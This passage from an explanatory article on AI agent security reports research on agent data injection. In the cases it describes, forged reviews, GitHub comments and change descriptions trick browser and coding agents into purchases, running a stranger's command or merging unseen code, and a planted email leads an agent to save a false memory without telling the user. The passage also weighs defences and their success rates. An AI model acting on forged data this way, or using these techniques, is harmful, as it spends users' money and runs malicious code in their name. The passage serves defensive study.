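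Keeping the cap on a separate service, as Coinbase does with its smart contract, prevents the agent from changing it by editing files on its computer. The agent could still bypass the cap if it found a card number or an unrestricted payment key on that computer. NVIDIA recommends giving the agent only the credentials it needs for the current task, preferably as short-lived tokens from a separate program. Network rules can also block everything except the payment gateway from connecting to the payment provider, which makes any key the agent finds harder to use.

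NVIDIA bases its advice on its team's experience and gives no figures for how many attacks the controls stop or how much useful work they prevent. Of these controls, the network rule would probably restrict a shopping agent the most. A coding agent may need only a few approved sites, but a shopping agent that can visit only approved shops will miss a cheaper coffee machine elsewhere. A developer could let the agent browse freely on a machine with no payment credentials and send proposed orders to a separate payment service. That service would still need rules on recipients and amounts, because the order could come from a malicious page.

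## False data that leads an agent to a permitted action

An agent with a £200 spending cap and a list of approved shops can still buy an unwanted £180 coffee machine from one of those shops. Choi, Kim and colleagues showed in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (posted 6 July 2026) that a stranger can cause an unwanted purchase by posting a product review. The researchers were from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Largosoft.

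An *agent data injection* is a false-data attack in which the planted text looks like a fact that the agent's own software supplied, such as who sent an email or which number belongs to which button. The agent continues the user's task but relies on the false fact.

### How free text passes for a trusted field

Most tool results mix facts recorded by a service with text that anyone could have written. In an email, for example, the mail service records the sender's address, but the sender writes the body. Labels and punctuation mark where each field starts and ends. Ordinary software parses these by strict rules, so a quotation mark inside the body can't end the body if the mail tool has flagged it as text. A language model infers the boundaries from how the text looks, so if the body contains something that resembles a second email from a colleague, the model may treat it as a separate email.

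Let I be the instructions in the context, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U. Choi and colleagues define each attack by what the model's output resembles:

- instruction injection: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)
- agent data injection: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

In an instruction injection, the model treats the attacker's text as if the developer or user had written it, whereas in an agent data injection it treats the text as if the mail service had supplied it. Training a model not to treat data as instructions protects the instructions, but does nothing to keep untrusted data separate from trusted data.

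SQL injection works only if the attacker types the exact character the database engine expects, but a model can accept malformed input. In tests on JSON, a common format for structured data, GPT-5.2 accepted forged fields in 36% to 43% of cases even when the punctuation was so wrong that a parser would reject it. Completeness mattered more than correct punctuation. Across six models, a complete fake record succeeded 31% to 43% of the time, compared with 12% to 20% for loose fake fields.

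In this case, the mail service recorded the true sender and the model misread the record, so developers can fix much of the problem without judging whether a stranger's claim is true. A false news report is harder to deal with because the agent's software usually has no record of what really happened.

### A purchase, a command and a missing check

The unwanted purchase attack worked on three web agents: Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. Their software gives the model a text summary of the page in which each button has a number, and keeps a private map from those numbers to the real buttons. The numbers run in order, so an attacker can predict them. In the attack, the user asked for a summary of customer reviews, and one review contained a fake button for reading more, with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When the agent chose that number to continue reading,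 the software pressed "Buy Now". The published demonstration with Claude in Chrome used a test shop.

The other two demonstrations worked on the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In one, the user asked for a fix that a project's maintainer had recommended in a discussion on GitHub, a site where developers share code. A stranger's comment included text forged to look like a maintainer's comment, and the agent attributed the stranger's command to the maintainer and ran it. The agents refused the same kind of command when it came openly from an unknown user.

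In the last demonstration, the user asked the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it looked good. The description of the change contained a forged record of the agent fetching the code, along with a harmless-looking result. The agent reviewed the fake result without ever fetching the real code, which was malicious, and merged the change.

Choi and colleagues also got ChatGPT and Claude to name the wrong sender of an email, which needs no permission beyond reading the mailbox.

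The attacker must know how the agent formats its data. Anyone can read that format in an open-source tool's code or observe it by running the agent locally. When a company builds the format on its own servers, Choi and colleagues had to get the model to reveal it. Choi told The Hacker News, a security news site, that this worked on GPT, Claude and Gemini models with varying effort.

The team reported the flaws to all the developers before submitting the paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper appeared. Choi said the three companies had confirmed that the attack is valid, but that the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned". The Hacker News knew of no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

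### Why a cap and a list of tools allow it

Suppose the coffee machine costs £180 and the user has asked only for a summary of its reviews. The code enforces a £200 cap, keeps a running total, and has lists of approved shops and permitted tools. The forged button leads to a purchase that passes every check because the price is under the cap, the shop is on the list and the agent is allowed to click. The cap still limits the loss to £200, but no rule checks whether the user wanted to buy anything.

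A developer could forbid purchases during a reading task, but the code can't forbid all clicks, because the agent may need to click to load more reviews. The agent's software has a map from numbers to buttons, and the code has to use it to identify the button being clicked. A monitor that receives only "click number 3" can't distinguish a purchase from loading the next page of reviews.

Comparing the button's number with the user's request wouldn't help either. CapLite's check works for account numbers because users can state them in a request, but nobody refers to a button by its number. The same check would block every click or send the user a question about each one.

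The same problem can occur without a button. In *SPA* (2026), a tampered invoice lets the attacker choose the account that receives a payment. *MetaPI* (2026) gives the example of a forged delivery address and explains why MELON's second run, which omits the user's request, can miss it. The agent makes the altered call only because of the user's request, so the second run may contain no matching call.

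### Success rates and defences

Choi and colleagues first tested the models outside an agent. They asked the models questions about structured records and web pages, such as who wrote the first comment, and counted how often the answers contained the attacker's data.

| Model | Structured records (JSON) | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
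| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Every web rate is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests a sample of about 15 attacks per model. The measured differences between models are therefore imprecise.

They then added 108 agent data injections to AgentDojo and ran them on an agent that used GPT-5.2. More than half of the attacks were in the Workspace suite and only nine were in Banking.

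| Defence | Type | Successful attacks out of 108 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | | 53 | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Detector for incoming text | 54 | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Model that reviews the agent's actions | 49 | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plan made in advance | 44 | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Unpredictable labels | 31 | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policies | Program made in advance | 27 | 25.0% |
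| CaMeL, normal | Tags and policies | 25 | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules on tool calls | 24 | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Tags that also cover indirect influence | 0 | 0.0% |

The detector flagged none of the 108 texts. AlignmentCheck sent 14 cases to a person for review but gave the right reason in only one, so the reviewer would usually have looked in the wrong place. Many attacks still worked when the agent planned its steps in advance, because the false value fitted into a step already planned. Progent stopped an attack when its rules restricted the argument the attacker had changed.

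Choi and colleagues reported a bug in CaMeL's normal mode to its designers. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool result, the software dropped the tag marking the value as untrusted. In the earlier example of Bob's tampered address, the bug would have defeated a rule requiring a trusted recipient. Strict mode blocked every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without the defence.

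Against the same undefended agent, 0.2% of AgentDojo's ordinary injections succeeded, or about 2 out of 935. The gap between this and 49.1% probably overstates how well the model resists planted orders, because the ordinary injections were ready-made, and GPT-5 Mini had also looked safe on AgentDojo's template until attackers adapted. Some of the attacks behind the 49.1% count as successful if the agent merely gives a false answer, so that figure isn't a rate of harmful actions.

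### Approval prompts that leave out the purchase

All the coding agents asked for approval before running a command, and Claude in Chrome asked before clicking. The prompts from Anthropic's products show why these requests gave little protection.

| Demonstration | What the prompt told the user | What the user needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Claude wants to click on this website | The click will buy a product |
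| Command | The command, described as the maintainer's suggestion | A stranger wrote the suggestion |
| Code review | The number of the change to merge | The agent never fetched the code |

The purchase prompt gave too little information. It used the same words for a click that turned a page and a click that spent £180, and a user who had asked for a summary of reviews would expect some clicks. The command prompt repeated the agent's mistake about who had suggested the command, and more explanation from the deceived model could have made the user more confident. The user could have caught the attack by opening the discussion on GitHub, but people use an agent partly to avoid doing that.

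Choi and colleagues didn't test the approval prompts on ordinary users, so we don't know how many would have approved. Claude for Chrome asks for approval by default, but some users never see a prompt because they use its "Act without asking" mode (The Hacker News, *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads*, 2026).

### Identifiers an attacker can't predict

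ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the purchase attack because it gives each button a random identifier when the agent reads the page. The reviewer has to write the fake button in advance, so they can't know the real button's identifier. If an identifier has six characters, each a lower-case letter or a digit, there are 36⁶ possibilities, or about 2.2 billion.

In the tests without an agent, random identifiers reduced the attack success rate on web pages to zero for all six models. When Choi and colleagues gave the attacker the correct identifier, the rate returned to between 60% and 100%. The identifiers therefore have to be new each time and hidden from the attacker.

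For structured records, the software added a random suffix to each field name, and the prompt told the model to trust only names with that suffix. This version still depends on the model following the prompt, but attack success rates in the same tests were 3% or less. It did worse in the agent tests, where 31 attacks succeeded. Most of these added a fake item to a list, such as an extra transaction in an account history, and the agent included it in the total without checking the field names. The defense had little effect on ordinary work, and the agent completed 83.3% of tasks.

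Removing suspicious punctuation from free text was less practical. It cut the attack success rate to 3% or less on structured records and to between 0% and 27% on web pages, but it also damaged links and file paths. Accuracy on unattacked web pages fell from at least 97.8% to between 67% and 81%.

### Trusted fields kept apart from free text

Software could also give the model trusted fields and free text separately. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) describes a design for system logs in which the main record holds only fields of fixed types, and free text stays in separate storage until the agent requests it. The protection weakens once the agent fetches the text, because the marks around it are only a cue to the model.

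Marks that an attacker can't type might strengthen the cue. *LTBD* (2026) trains a model to recognise boundary marks that ordinary text can't reproduce. Forged copies of the marks raised attack success on one 7-billion-parameter model only from 0.00% to 0.48%. That test used planted instructions rather than false data, so it doesn't show whether similar marks could stop a model from mistaking text in the body of an email for the sender's name.

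Code can also check where a value came from just before a tool uses it. In *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), software attaches a signed origin label to each value and checks the signature before any critical tool call. Even an attacker who controls the agent can't forge a trusted label without the signing key. CaMeL's strict mode is the closest design that Choi and colleagues tested, and its low completion rate shows that this approach can keep an agent from finishing many tasks when most of its work involves outside text.

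The forged code review has a simpler remedy. The software that runs the tools can log each call, so it could refuse to merge a change unless it has logged the agent fetching that version of the code. Choi and colleagues didn't test this rule, and it wouldn't ensure a competent review.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) uses a similar log of which tools ran to check an agent's saved notes about work it has supposedly done. An earlier defence, SENTINEL, looked for signs of forgery in the notes themselves. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues reported that SENTINEL cut attack success to as low as 0%. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* reports that an attacker who knew SENTINEL's list of signs could remove all of its protection by rewording the notes, but rewording them doesn't change the log.

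### Confirmations written by code

For a purchase, ordinary code could write the confirmation, naming the product, price and seller. The agent's software already maps numbers to buttons, so it can detect that a click will place an order. The code should take the details from the shop's order system, because text on the product page may include the attacker's review. AP2's trusted surface works on a similar principle.

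Choi and colleagues didn't test confirmations of this kind. A user who saw "coffee machine, £180" after asking for a summary would have a good chance of noticing the problem. If the user was buying a coffee machine and the attacker had switched the seller, they would have to read the seller's name carefully to notice. The code should also reserve these confirmations for purchases and similar actions, so they stay rare.

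A useful confirmation for the maintainer's command is harder to build. GitHub records which account posted each comment, but the software must also determine which comment the command came from. The model chose the command after reading the whole discussion, so the software would need to track data from the comments to the command, or require the command to match one comment exactly.

### A false fact saved for later

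Better prompts at the moment of purchase might not stop an attack on an agent's memory. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied personal agents that keep notes between sessions. The attacker sends one email. While handling the inbox, the agent saves a false fact or preference from the email without mentioning it in its reply. When the user asks a related question in a later session, the agent relies on the saved note.

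An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the note, kept quiet about it and later acted on it. This happened in 87.5% of 56 test cases with OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% with an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit running Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates apply only to false facts already known to change an agent's behaviour once saved, because Zhang and colleagues had inserted candidate facts directly into an agent's memory and discarded those that had no effect.

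By the later session, the email is no longer in the context. A monitor that tracks only the current session's inputs would find the user's question and the agent's own notes, and might treat both as trusted. Code could permanently label any note taken from a stranger's email with its source, and apply the same restrictions to the note as to the email. It could also ask the user before saving anything from outside text, but users would soon tire of being asked about every changed flight time.
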